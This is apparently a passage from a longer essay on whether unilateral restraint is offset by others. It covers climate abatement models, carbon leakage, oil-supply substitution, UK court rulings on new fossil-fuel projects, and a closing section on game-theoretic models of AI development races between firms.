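A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it is emitted, so a cut by one country benefits all of them. Other governments may then feel less need to cut their own emissions. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, used a simple model to study this response. He had in mind environmental groups that press their own government to set a good example, and he concluded that the example might achieve little and could even raise total emissions.

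### Hoel's reaction formula

Each country chooses its abatement, the amount by which it reduces emissions below what they would be with no climate policy. In the version that Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, sets out, country 2 gets a benefit *B* from the two countries' combined abatement, *q*₁ + *q*₂, and pays a cost *C* for its own. It keeps cutting until the last tonne costs as much as that tonne is worth to it:

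*B*′(*q*₁ + *q*₂) = *C*′(*q*₂)

If country 1 cuts a little more, country 2 has to adjust until the two sides are equal again. Both sides must therefore change by the same amount:

*B*″ × (d*q*₁ + d*q*₂) = *C*″ × d*q*₂, so d*q*₂/d*q*₁ = *B*″ ÷ (*C*″ − *B*″)

*B*″ measures how quickly the value of an extra tonne of abatement falls as total abatement grows, and *C*″ measures how quickly the cost of an extra tonne rises as a country abates more. With *B*″ = −1 and *C*″ = 3, the result is −1/4, so country 2 reduces its abatement by a quarter of whatever country 1 adds.

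For example, suppose the last tonne abated is worth 35 − *Q* dollars to each of two countries, where *Q* is their total abatement in millions of tonnes. That tonne costs the country abating it $3 times its own abatement in millions of tonnes. Each country then abates 7 million tonnes, where the last tonne's value and cost are both $21. If country 1 raises its abatement to 11 million tonnes, country 2 reduces its own to 6 million, and the total rises from 14 million to 17 million. Country 1 ends up $49.5 million worse off and country 2 $78 million better off.

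To give country 1 a reason to do this, Hoel assumed that it gets an extra benefit, *h*, from each tonne of its own abatement. An *h* of $15 would produce the cut in the example. This benefit plays the same role as a donor's warm glow, and Brandt complains that the model leaves it just as unexplained.

If each tonne does the same damage however many others are emitted, *B*″ is zero and country 2 doesn't react. This may be nearly true for a single country's emissions. Carbon dioxide warms the planet by roughly 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, so a country about the size of Germany that eliminated 600 million tonnes a year for ten years would prevent about 0.003°C of warming. Even if the harm from another tonne rises in proportion to warming, at 2°C the cut would lower that harm by about 0.14%, and other governments would have practically the same reason to abate as before. They would offset the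 cut completely only if they worked back from a fixed limit on warming and did whatever abatement the first country had left undone.

The offset also depends on how the rest of the world is divided into countries. Nine countries identical to country 2 would together cancel three quarters of the extra abatement, for the same reason that the offset is large among many donors. But if country 2 split into nine equal countries, they would together cancel only about 4%. Each would get a ninth of the benefit that country 2 got from the same abatement, so, like a small NATO member, it would do very little at first and have little to cut back.

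Timing also matters, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Harstad points out that a country that emits more now induces others to emit less later. A government that expects this has a reason to delay its own cuts.

### Cuts made before a negotiation

Hoel's second result concerns countries that are about to bargain over a treaty. Suppose two countries can each cut emissions by another 4 million tonnes at $30 a tonne, and each tonne cut is worth $20 to each country. Neither will make the cut alone. If they sign a treaty, both make the cut and each gains $40 million.

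Now suppose campaigners in country 1 persuade their government to make its cut whatever country 2 does. Country 2 then gets $80 million in benefits without signing an agreement. Signing would cost it $120 million and bring it only another $80 million, and country 1 has nothing left to offer in exchange. Country 2 therefore refuses to sign, and the two countries abate 4 million tonnes instead of 8 million.

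Country 1 could usually still offer something, but at a higher cost. In the earlier example, both countries abate 10 million tonnes under a treaty that splits the gains evenly, which is worth $350 million to each. But if country 1 has committed to 11 million even without a treaty, country 2 gets $396.5 million if the talks fail, so it won't accept the old terms. The usual formula for such bargains maximises the product of the two sides' gains from agreeing. Under that formula, country 1 now abates about 12.2 million tonnes and country 2 about 8.15 million. The total rises by about a third of a million tonnes, though it can fall if costs rise more steeply for country 1.

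Endres and Finus (1998), in *Playing a Better Global Warming Game*, showed that greener governments can end up with a treaty that has lower targets and is less stable, because the others behave strategically. Konrad and Thum (2014), in *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information*, considered governments that don't know one another's costs. If one country commits to high abatement beforehand, there is less to gain from a global deal, which makes an efficient deal less likely.

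Zagonari (1998), in *International Pollution Problems*, replied to Hoel with a model in which governments adjust their policies over time as pollution changes. In one version, where one country doesn't care about the environment, two countries acting separately can end up with less pollution than under a treaty, but only if the other country cares a great deal about future generations and has little bargaining power. A treaty would then mostly reflect the wishes of the country that doesn't care, so the green country reduces pollution more by acting alone. These conditions are narrow, but Bertinelli, Marchiori and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *The Impact of Unilateral Commitment on Transboundary Pollution*, finding that a country with a strict enough environmental target can more than make up for the other's free riding.

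All these bargaining results assume that a treaty binds the countries that sign it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. A country that cuts early therefore gives up less than it would have in the kind of negotiation Hoel described, because it could not have traded that cut for a binding promise.

### Trade and the price of dirty goods

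The countries in Hoel's model share an atmosphere but don't trade. *Free Trade and Global Warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2003) adds trade and finds that other governments' reaction can change sign. The model has a clean good and a dirty one, such as steel. Each government decides how many pollution permits to issue to its firms. When rich countries issue fewer permits, they make less steel, and its world price rises.

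A poorer country then has three reasons to change its own number of permits. Free riding works as before: the planet is cleaner, so the government can afford to let its firms pollute more. The second reason is substitution. Dearer steel makes a permit more valuable to steelmakers, so the government is tempted to issue more. This is the familiar problem of leakage, except that here the government decides how much of it to allow. (Consumers push the other way, since clean air is now cheaper relative to steel, but their effect is smaller as long as the country makes any steel.)

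The third is an income effect. A country that exports steel gets richer when the price rises, and richer people want a cleaner environment, so the government has a reason to issue fewer permits. Copeland and Taylor call this bootstrapping. For a country that imports steel, the income effect works in reverse.

Suppose a country makes nothing but steel, spends 40% of its income on it, and suffers constant damage from each tonne of emissions, so free riding plays no role. If the price of steel rises by 10%, an emission permit is worth 10% more in money. The country's cost of living rises by 4%, so both the permit and the national income are worth about 6% more in real terms. If people's willingness to pay for a cleaner environment rises one and a half times as fast as their income, it goes up by 9%. That is more than the 6% rise in the real value of a permit, so the government cuts emissions.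 If willingness to pay rises more slowly than income, the government allows more emissions.

So a cut in rich countries can lead poorer ones to cut too, even though every government is looking after its own interests. But if the steel exporters cut first, the rich importers lose from the higher price and emit more. On these assumptions, the rich countries should go first.

Copeland and Taylor acknowledge that the strength of these effects is unclear. They cite a finding that a country with 1% more income per head accepted a cut about 0.1% deeper under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set targets for rich countries. That suggests a link between income and climate policy, but a weaker one than their result needs. The income effect also depends on which dirty good a country sells. When rich countries burn less oil, its price falls, so an oil exporter gets poorer and the income effect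 pushes its emissions up.

### Cheaper technology

Hoel's later work weakened his first result. *Unilateral Emission Reductions and Cross-Country Technology Spillovers* (Golombek and Hoel, 2004) dropped the assumption that each country's technology is fixed. A government that restricts emissions gives firms a reason to invent cleaner methods, which other countries can then use. The paper identified cases in which cuts in some countries reduce emissions in others.

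In the numerical example, country 2 reduced its abatement from 7 million tonnes to 6 million when country 1 raised its own to 11 million. If country 1's effort also makes abatement a third cheaper in country 2, country 2 abates 8 million tonnes instead. The offset rate goes from plus a quarter to minus a quarter, although country 2 is as selfish as before. A fall in costs of about 19% would bring the offset to zero.

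Solar power is the best-known case. In 2000, Germany guaranteed producers of solar electricity a high price for twenty years. By 2010 it was installing about two fifths of the world's new panels, although it isn't especially sunny. Mideksa (2021), in *Leadership and Climate Policy*, notes that European policy helped Chinese manufacturers acquire the technology and skills to make panels. Electricity from a new large solar plant cost about 90% less in 2023 than in 2010, and by 2024 China was installing more than half of the world's new capacity.

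Germany caused only part of that fall. China subsidised its factories, other countries subsidised panels too, and some improvements would have come anyway. Gerarden (2023), in *Demanding Innovation*, estimated that subsidies to buyers raised the number of panels installed worldwide by 49% between 2010 and 2015, even before counting the innovation they encouraged. Including that innovation raised the estimated benefits to society by at least 22%. His model also implies that a subsidy in one country increases the use of solar power in others, because manufacturers sell the improved panels everywhere.

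A government that wants cheap electricity has reason to respond in this way even if it doesn't care about the climate. This makes the effect more dependable than an appeal to good example, but limits it to cuts that produce something others can copy. A country that meets its target by closing a steelworks and importing the steel gives other countries no new technology to adopt.

### Learning from the country that goes first

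Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues, in *Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation*, list nine ways others may react to a country that cuts emissions first. Three raise emissions elsewhere: free riding, cheaper fuel, and the relocation of dirty industry. The other six lower them, and several depend on information.

Suppose a carbon tax would cost a government 6 and be worth 10 to it if the tax works but only 2 if it doesn't, with a 40% chance of success. On average the tax is worth 5.2, less than it costs, so the government won't try it. If a similar country tries the tax first and it works, the second country will adopt it. If it fails, the second country will do nothing, just as it would have without the trial. The trial can therefore increase what the second country does but not reduce it, provided the two countries are alike enough for the result to carry over.

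Brandt's answer to Hoel also relies on information. If costs are similar across countries and one government discovers that cutting emissions is cheap, the others would like to know. They have no reason to believe an announcement, but a deep cut is convincing because a government with high costs wouldn't make it. However, the country that moves first is likely to be the one that expects the strongest response from others, so it is likely to be disappointed. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions.

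Mideksa models signalling and crowding out together. A follower that learns abatement is cheap wants to do more, but it also sees that the leader has already done a lot. If the second effect is strong enough, the leader's extra effort adds nothing to the total. Technology that makes the follower's own cuts cheaper can make the leader's extra effort raise the total again. Mideksa also suggests that small cuts can mislead other countries about the cost of abatement. The Kyoto Protocol required cuts of only about 5% from rich countries, which may have led poorer ones to believe that cutting was expensive.

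Schwerhoff and colleagues think the helpful reactions may well outweigh the harmful ones. *Will leading by example help in mitigating climate change* (2017), a comment on Schwerhoff's earlier work, argues that free riding and leakage may dominate, and that a leader should instead form a club and penalise the trade of countries outside it. The disagreement is hard to settle with theory because most of the nine effects lack a reliable estimate.

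### What other governments have done

Researchers who study the spread of policies usually find that governments copy each other. Schwerhoff and colleagues cite Volden's finding that American states were more likely to copy a policy that had succeeded elsewhere, and Shipan and Volden's finding that smaller American cities followed larger ones. Lovely and Popp found that environmental rules in one country made rules in others more likely, because the technology needed to comply had become easier to get.

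Fankhauser, Gennaioli and Collins (2016) found that countries were more likely to pass climate laws when others had passed similar ones. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2023), in *Global benefits of the international diffusion of carbon pricing policies*, found that a country was more likely to put a price on carbon after its neighbours and other closely connected countries had. They calculated that, for most countries, the emission cuts from other countries copying their policy could exceed the cuts at home.

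That would mean an offset rate below −1, so the evidence deserves some suspicion. As with NATO's members, common causes can look like imitation, since neighbours hear the same scientific warnings and buy the same cheap solar panels. A government can also copy a law without reducing emissions, for example by setting a carbon price too low to change anyone's behaviour. Imitation is not always voluntary, either. Since January 2026 the European Union has charged importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement, with a deduction for any carbon price already paid abroad. A country that exports to the EU can therefore collect that money itself by setting its own carbon price.

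Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, argued more broadly that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, and whether or not a treaty exists to stop free riding. On their account, climate politics is mainly a fight within each country between those who would lose from a policy, such as coal companies and their workers, and those who would gain. A government may therefore do little because its country has a strong coal lobby, rather than because it is free riding.

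Kennard and Schnakenberg replied in the same journal in 2023 that the standard theory doesn't require governments to react to each other. When marginal damage is constant, the countries in Hoel's model free ride heavily even though they don't respond to each other's emissions. But evidence that governments don't respond to each other does count against the claim that they will cancel a unilateral cut. Both sides can be right about whether others would cancel the cut, which is what matters to a country considering acting alone.

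The two explanations are also hard to tell apart in particular cases, because a government with domestic reasons for doing little will often find it convenient to blame other countries. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol in 2011, and its environment minister complained that the treaty didn't cover the United States or China. But Canada was also far from meeting its target, and its oil industry was growing.

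### Voters

Democratic governments might still react if voters resented paying for a benefit that others enjoyed for nothing. For *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2014) surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries. Few wanted their country to limit its use of fossil fuels only if others did the same. Many more were willing to punish polluting countries in other ways, such as economic sanctions.

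In survey experiments in the United States and China, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019) varied what respondents learned about other countries' behaviour. News that others had failed to keep their commitments made little difference to support for the Paris Agreement. But Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, found that people in large Western economies supported a costly climate policy more when other countries would adopt it too.

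The surveys asked about different things, which may explain the different answers. In one, respondents heard that a foreign government had missed a target. In the other, they chose between paying alone and paying together. Respondents also weren't spending their own money. Neither result looks like crowding out.

### The American withdrawals from Paris

The United States has provided the most visible test by announcing that it would do less rather than more to cut emissions. Other governments should then have done more if emission cuts are strategic substitutes, and less if they are complements.

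Donald Trump announced the first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in June 2017. It took effect in November 2020, and Joe Biden reversed it three months later. No other country left. Turkey's president said that the American decision made his parliament less likely to ratify the agreement, and Turkey didn't ratify it until 2021. However, the EU adopted a goal in 2019 of climate neutrality by 2050, and China, Japan and South Korea announced similar goals in September and October 2020, before Biden was elected. Some of these governments may have expected him to win. They also had their own reasons, including industries that hoped to sell batteries and solar panels.

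The clearest substitution happened inside the United States. On the day of Trump's announcement, the governors of California, New York and Washington formed an alliance of states that promised to meet the Paris goals. Michael Bloomberg's foundation offered to pay the American share of the UN climate secretariat's budget, a few million dollars a year, and did so again in 2025. This offset close to 100% of the American contribution to that budget.

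Trump ordered a second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. Earlier in January 2026, he also announced that the United States would leave the underlying 1992 UN climate treaty, which it had stayed in during the first withdrawal. Indonesia's climate envoy asked in early 2025 why his country should comply with the Paris Agreement if the United States would not. But Indonesia stayed in, and no other country had left by the time the US withdrawal took effect.

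The targets that governments announced in 2025 don't show an obvious response to the American withdrawal in either direction. The EU promised to cut emissions by between 66.25% and 72.5% from 1990 levels by 2035. China promised to cut its emissions by 7 to 10% from their peak by the same year. This was its first target for an absolute reduction, though many analysts had hoped for about 30%. The UN Environment Programme estimated that the American withdrawal itself would add about 0.1°C to projected warming.

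A reaction from China would matter most, but its 2025 target is hard to interpret. In 2014, Xi Jinping announced China's goals for the Paris Agreement jointly with Barack Obama, after months of talks in which each side's offer helped bring about the other's. In 2025, Xi had no American offer to match. China's modest target may reflect that, or a slowing economy and a habit of promising less than it expects to achieve.

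Besides withdrawing from the Paris Agreement, the United States has tried to block climate measures by other countries. In October 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization were due to adopt a charge on shipping emissions, which a large majority had backed in April. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, and the meeting voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. The threats to trade swayed governments that had barely reacted to the American withdrawal from Paris.

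## Carbon leakage and oil left in the ground

A unilateral emission cut can also raise emissions abroad without any government deciding to respond. When a country puts a price on carbon, its steel becomes more expensive and its power stations buy less coal. Foreign steelmakers then gain customers and foreign power stations can buy coal more cheaply, so both have a reason to emit more. Carbon leakage is the share of the original cut that these market changes offset by raising emissions elsewhere. Estimates of leakage usually hold other governments' policies fixed, whereas in Copeland and Taylor's model governments also respond to the new prices.

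### Factories that move and fuel that gets cheaper

Making a tonne of steel in a blast furnace releases about two tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a carbon price of €75 a tonne adds about €150 to its cost. A German mill that pays this may lose orders to a mill in a country with no carbon price, or its owner may build the next furnace there. Leakage can also happen through fuel prices, even if no factory moves. If Europe burns less coal, the world price falls, and power stations in Asia burn some of the coal Europe no longer uses.

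*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews research on schemes that cap total emissions and require firms to hold a tradable permit for each tonne. In 25 modelling studies, forecast leakage ranged from −8% to 90% and averaged 27%. Leakage can be negative when cleaner technology spreads abroad.

Much of this range comes from the choice of model and scenario. Models of the whole economy gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than narrower models. Branger, Quirion and Chevallier (2016), in *Carbon leakage and competitiveness*, put the typical range for whole-economy models at 5% to 25%, with higher forecasts for steel and cement. Leakage also falls as more countries take part, because fewer countries are left for production to move to. A study cited by Chen and colleagues forecast that 28% of the EU's cut would leak through lost competitiveness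 if the EU acted alone, but only 3% if China joined.

Researchers have found much less leakage in data from the EU's own emissions trading system, which began in 2005. Branger and co-authors tested whether a higher carbon price raised the EU's net imports of cement and steel, and concluded that demand at home and abroad mattered more. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, found no evidence of leakage in manufacturing trade, whether measured by value or by the carbon released in making the goods. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, studied the emissions that multinationals reported for each region between 2007 and 2014 and found no significant shift of pollution out of Europe.

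Studies of investment are less reassuring. Chen and colleagues report that firms covered by the EU system invested more abroad, especially in industries that trade heavily or can move easily, though one study found a small overall effect.

The forecasts may still be right even though the measured rates are low. For most of the period, the EU gave free permits to the factories most exposed to foreign competition. The studies also can't detect leakage through fuel prices. They compare firms or industries facing a higher carbon price with others facing a lower one, and if Europe's cut makes coal cheaper worldwide, both groups can buy it at the lower price.

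Leakage is easier to find in electricity, because a power station across a state border can supply the same customers. After a group of north-eastern American states capped emissions from their power stations, gas-fired stations in neighbouring states generated more. In a model of California's scheme, leakage was 45%. In China's regional trial schemes, firms moved investment elsewhere even though the carbon price averaged only about $5 a tonne. But in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, companies also cut emissions at sites the schemes didn't cover.

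### The EU's border charge

The EU is replacing free permits with its charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which entered its full phase in January 2026. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Companies that import at least 50 tonnes of these goods a year must buy certificates for the carbon released in making them. The certificate price follows the average price in the EU's own permit auctions (European Commission, *First CBAM certificate price is now available*, 2026). For the first quarter of 2026, it was €75.36 a tonne (Balkan Green Energy News, 2026).

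The charge is meant to remove the advantage foreign producers have when selling in Europe. It doesn't help a European mill that exports to Brazil and competes there with steel that carries no carbon cost, and it doesn't stop coal from getting cheaper elsewhere. A foreign company could also send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest at home without reducing its emissions. In the modelling studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, border charges lowered leakage by about 8 percentage points, so most of the average forecast leakage would remain.

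It is too early to measure the charge's effects. Importers don't have to hand over their first certificates until 30 September 2027. According to ICAP, an international forum on carbon trading, the EU is reducing free permits for the industries concerned by 2.5% a year in 2026 and 2027. Importers get a matching discount, so a foreign producer as clean as the EU's benchmark pays for only about 2.5% of its emissions in the first year. A study of trade in 2026 would therefore measure the effect of only a small fraction of the eventual charge.

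### When a producer holds back

Countries can also cut emissions by leaving fossil fuels in the ground. This raises the price of fuel instead of lowering it, which gives other producers a reason to extract more and consumers a reason to burn less.

How much rivals replace depends on two elasticities. Let *s* be the percentage by which other producers raise their output when the price rises by 1%, and *d* the percentage by which consumers cut back. Suppose a small producer withholds an amount *q* from a world market of size *Q*, and the price rises by a fraction *p*. Others then produce about *spQ* more and consumers burn *dpQ* less. Together these must make up for the missing fuel:

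*spQ* + *dpQ* = *q*, so *pQ* = *q* ÷ (*s* + *d*)

The others' extra output is *s* times *pQ*, so the share of the cut that they replace is

offset rate = *s* ÷ (*s* + *d*)

Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels of oil a day, *s* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.4. If a producer withholds 1 million barrels a day, the price rises by 1%. Rivals pump 600,000 barrels more, replacing 60% of the cut, and consumers burn 400,000 less. Unlike the offset among donors, this rate doesn't approach 100% just because there are many rivals, since *s* already describes their combined response.

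The offset rate depends on the ratio of the elasticities, not their size. One study found that both elasticities were only about 0.01, even in the long run. With those values, the offset rate would still be 50%, but withholding 1% of the world's oil would raise the price by about 50% instead of 1%.

The same reasoning gives the leakage when a country burns less fuel. The price falls, and consumers elsewhere take up *d* ÷ (*s* + *d*) of the cut, which is 40% in the example. The two leakage rates always add up to 100%, so using less oil is most effective in markets where withholding it is least effective. If a country reduces its production and consumption by the same amount, the world price doesn't change and there is no leakage.

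Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues (2014), in *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country*, applied this approach to Norway, which produced about 2% of the world's oil. They set both long-run elasticities at 0.5, which in the simple formula gives an offset of 50%. They then added three complications. OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters, chooses its output to maximise its income, which raises the offset to 55%. Higher oil prices make some consumers switch to coal and gas, which cancels another 9% of the cut. And the oil that replaces Norway's generally takes more energy to extract, which cancels about 1% more. So for every 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide in the oil that Norway leaves in the ground, world emissions fall by about 35 tonnes.

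The result depends heavily on how the oil market works:

| Assumption | Net cut if Norway produces 100 tonnes less | Net cut if Norway burns 100 tonnes less |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 35 | 68 |
| OPEC behaves like any other producer | 38 | 65 |
| OPEC keeps its output fixed | 49 | 54 |
| Supply responds twice as much as demand | 20 | 83 |
| Demand responds twice as much as supply | 53 | 50 |
| OPEC keeps the oil price fixed | Less than 1 | 103 |

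(The last figure exceeds 100 because burning less oil also avoids the emissions from extracting it.)

Withholding oil can be good policy even when the offset is high, because some oil is barely profitable. In the main case, Fæhn and colleagues found that Norway could achieve a given cut in world emissions most cheaply by getting two thirds of it from lower oil production. At that point, giving up oil costs about $119 per tonne of carbon dioxide it would have released, while cutting emissions from Norwegian consumption costs about $227 per tonne. After adjusting for their respective leakage rates, both cost about $336 per tonne of world emissions avoided. Relying only on lower consumption would more than double the total cost.

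*Buy Coal!* (Harstad, 2012) proposes a way to avoid the offset altogether. When a group of countries withholds fuel, the price rises a little and deposits that were just too expensive to use become worth opening. If the group buys those deposits first and leaves them closed, rivals have nothing to open, so *s* is zero for a small price rise. The deposits should also be cheap, since their owners expected to earn little from them. However, Fæhn and colleagues warn that buyers may not know what a deposit is worth, contracts may be incomplete, or negotiations may fail.

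In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní national park untouched if other countries paid it $3.6 billion. It had received only about $13 million when it gave up in 2013.

### Why rivals rarely replace every barrel

People who oppose leaving oil in the ground often say that if we don't produce it, someone else will. Taken literally, this means an offset rate of 100%. The formula gives that rate only if *d* is zero, meaning consumers buy the same amount at any price, or *s* is infinite, meaning rivals can supply any additional amount at the same cost.

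Even near-complete replacement wouldn't make the claim harmless, and it would require rivals to respond very strongly to price. If *d* is 0.4, rivals replace 99% of the oil left in the ground only if *s* is about 40, meaning a 1% rise in price leads them to increase output by 40%. Oil companies can't do that, because the next barrel usually comes from deeper water or a smaller field and costs more to produce.

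OPEC could produce the same result as a strategic choice, if it had enough spare capacity. If it always pumped enough to hold the price steady, consumers would have no reason to cut back, which is why Norway's restraint achieves almost nothing in the last row of the table.

A fixed cap on emissions can make leakage complete. If a factory covered by the EU's trading system closes, another factory can buy its permits and emit the same amount. Fæhn and colleagues therefore excluded the sectors covered by the system when they looked for ways to cut Norway's consumption. The offset is less certain now that the EU has begun cancelling some surplus permits.

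### The replacement argument in court

The argument has come up in British planning cases. The UK Supreme Court's *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024) concerned a plan to extract oil from six wells in Surrey over 20 years. The council had approved it without assessing the emissions from burning the oil. By three votes to two, the court held that the law required the council to assess them, since everyone agreed that the oil would inevitably be burnt.

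Lord Leggatt, who wrote the majority judgment, also rejected full replacement. He cited a UN report's finding that each barrel left undeveloped in one region reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels in the long run, which implies an offset of 40% to 80%. But the case was about what an environmental assessment must cover, so the UK Supreme Court didn't have to decide how much of the oil other producers would replace.

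Three months later, the High Court examined the argument more closely in *FoE v SoS Levelling Up, Housing & Communities & others* (2024). West Cumbria Mining wanted to dig more than 60 million tonnes of steelmaking coal at Whitehaven, in north-west England, by 2049. The company said its coal would replace American coal almost tonne for tonne, so the mine would add nothing to world emissions.

The company relied on both conditions for full replacement. It argued that steelmakers' demand for coal doesn't depend on its price, and that American mines act as "swing suppliers", switching production on and off as demand changes. Mr Justice Holgate pointed out that this left open whether the American coal would stay in the ground if European steelmakers stopped buying it, or whether someone elsewhere would buy it.

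American mines were already supplying Europe, but the new mine at Whitehaven would have been harmless only if they had cut production because it opened and kept it lower for about 25 years.

A small shortfall from full replacement would also have mattered a great deal. Michael Grubb, an expert witness for the objectors, estimated that burning the mine's coal would release 220 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If American mines cut back by 99% of Whitehaven's output, the remaining 1% would add 2.2 million tonnes, more than the 1.85 million the company expected the mine's operations to emit. The company later argued that its mine would be cleaner than its American rivals and its coal would travel less far, so the shortfall could reach 8% before total emissions rose. The judge noted that even an 8% shortfall meant about 55 million tonnes of American coal staying in the ground.

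The minister approved the Whitehaven coal mine on the basis that it would not increase emissions overall, although the planning inspector had found only that its coal would replace American coal "to some extent". The High Court quashed the permission. Landmark Chambers' *High Court quashes Whitehaven coal mine permission* reports that the court found the minister's approach to substitution inconsistent and irrational. The court was reviewing whether the decision was lawful, and did not estimate how much American coal would be replaced.

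Objectors had also raised the possibility of crowding in. John Ashton, a former British climate diplomat, told the planning inquiry that Britain had used its own cuts in coal to persuade other countries to cut theirs, and that a new mine would make this harder. The judge held that the minister had not dealt with this objection properly, but he didn't rule on whether Ashton was right.

Two North Sea projects, the Jackdaw gas field and the Rosebank oil field, raised the same issue. In the Court of Session's *Petitions by Greenpeace Limited and Uplift for Judicial Review* (2025), all parties accepted that the government had approved both unlawfully, because nobody had assessed the emissions from burning the fuel. The court quashed the approvals but suspended the effect of its order until the government had decided again whether to approve the projects, as Slaughter and May's *Scottish court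 quashes consents for North Sea oil and gas fields* explains.

Developers who claim that their fuel will replace imports now have to support the claim with evidence. The UK government's *Further Information Request Jackdaw* (2025) quotes guidance that asks them to show both that the replacement will happen and that nobody else would want those imports. The second condition is very hard to meet for oil, because oil that Britain turns away can usually be sold elsewhere at a slightly lower price.

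Supporters of Jackdaw have also made the more modest argument that without the field Britain would rely more on imports with higher emissions. *Jackdaw gas field should be approved, says leading energy academic* (energy-pedia, 2026) reported this view in August, while the project was awaiting environmental consent. Higher emissions per unit of imported gas would not be enough to make the field good for the climate. Suppose that burning a given amount of gas releases 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, extracting it from Jackdaw adds 5, and producing and shipping the same amount of imported gas adds 15. Leaving Jackdaw's gas in the ground would then raise world emissions only if other producers replaced more than about 91% of it.

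## Models of AI races: what a rival does when one developer stops

If the danger from AI depends on the most advanced system anywhere, restraint is a weakest-link good, meaning that the developer that holds back least determines how safe everyone is. One company can therefore stop without making anyone safer, even if its rivals don't react.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have equally capable systems, and each expects to improve its own by 10 points this year. Alder then cancels its plans. What happens next depends on Birch:

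| Birch's response | Birch's progress | Improvement in the most capable system | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as planned | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Speeds up because Alder has stopped | 12 | 12 | 0.2 |
| Slows down because Alder has stopped | 4 | 4 | −0.6 |

If Birch carries on at the same pace, the danger is the same as if Alder had not stopped. If Birch speeds up because Alder stopped, even a small offset increases the danger, whereas in the gravel example an offset rate of 0.2 would still have left four fifths of the gain.

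A stop by the leader is worth more than a stop by a laggard, because only the leader's stop directly holds back the most capable system. If Alder stops when it is 10 points ahead, that system stays as it is for a year while Birch catches up, even if Birch ignores the stop. Some dangers also add up across companies. If thieves might steal a dangerous model from any company, stopping removes Alder's share of that risk whatever Birch does.

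### Fudenberg and Koh's stopping game

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, modelled a race in which only the most advanced technology matters for safety. Two firms improve their technology at the same constant speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could end both firms' profits for ever. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built. Because the speed is fixed, a rival can't go faster when the other firm stops and can only choose when to stop itself.

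Suppose Birch has already stopped, and Alder is deciding whether to work for another month. The extra month would raise Alder's profits permanently by 3%, with a 2% chance of disaster. Alder would be risking all its future profits to make them slightly larger, but at these odds the gamble pays. Once the monthly risk reaches 3%, it no longer does. In general, a firm whose rival has stopped should stop when

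proportional gain in profit from advancing ≤ hazard rate

where the hazard rate is the chance of disaster per unit of time. The discount rate drops out, because the gain and the loss both apply to all future profits. The firms ignore harm to anyone else, so they may accept a risk that the public would not.

A firm whose rival is still working faces a different choice. One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows why. With time in years, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers it at 25%, and the firm discounts the future at 10%. The hazard rate is 1, so a continuing race would end in disaster after a year on average. The table gives the value of a firm's future profits, in years of its current profit:

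| | Rival stops | Rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stops | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Firm never stops | 1.7 | 1.2 |

If its rival stops, a firm does far better by stopping too. If the rival never stops, a firm that stops loses business and still faces the risk, so it does better to keep going. Each firm therefore wants to stop if and only if the other does, which makes restraint a strategic complement. At lower hazard rates, where advancing is worth the risk, a firm keeps advancing for a while after its rival has stopped.

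Fudenberg and Koh show that when each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race always ends between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and believed the rival would make no more progress. Neither firm goes past the upper limit, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and have no reason to continue.

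In another example, the firms compete for market share. A firm that is level with its rival gains profit at a rate of 80% per unit of progress, 30% from a better product and 50% from taking customers. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows at 40% per unit. The upper limit is about 3.5 units, where the hazard rate reaches 0.8. A firm whose rival is stuck at the start already has most of the customers, so it gains less from further progress and stops at about 1.9 units, where the hazard rate is 0.43. Competition for customers can thus nearly double the hazard rate that firms accept.

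Suppose both firms would have stopped at 3.5 units, but Alder stops for good at 1. By the same formulas, Birch then stops at about 2.3, because it has fewer customers left to win as it pulls ahead. Alder has held back about 2.5 units and Birch about 1.1, so the offset rate is roughly −0.5.

This crowding in depends on the assumption that a firm profits less from progress when its rival is further behind. If the rival's position didn't affect that profit, Birch would stop at the same point as before and Alder's sacrifice would achieve nothing. If progress were worth more to a firm that was well ahead, perhaps because it could then take over the whole market, Birch would go further than it had planned. Fudenberg and Koh exclude that case by assumption, so their model is not evidence that it won't happen.

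### Slow news and distrust

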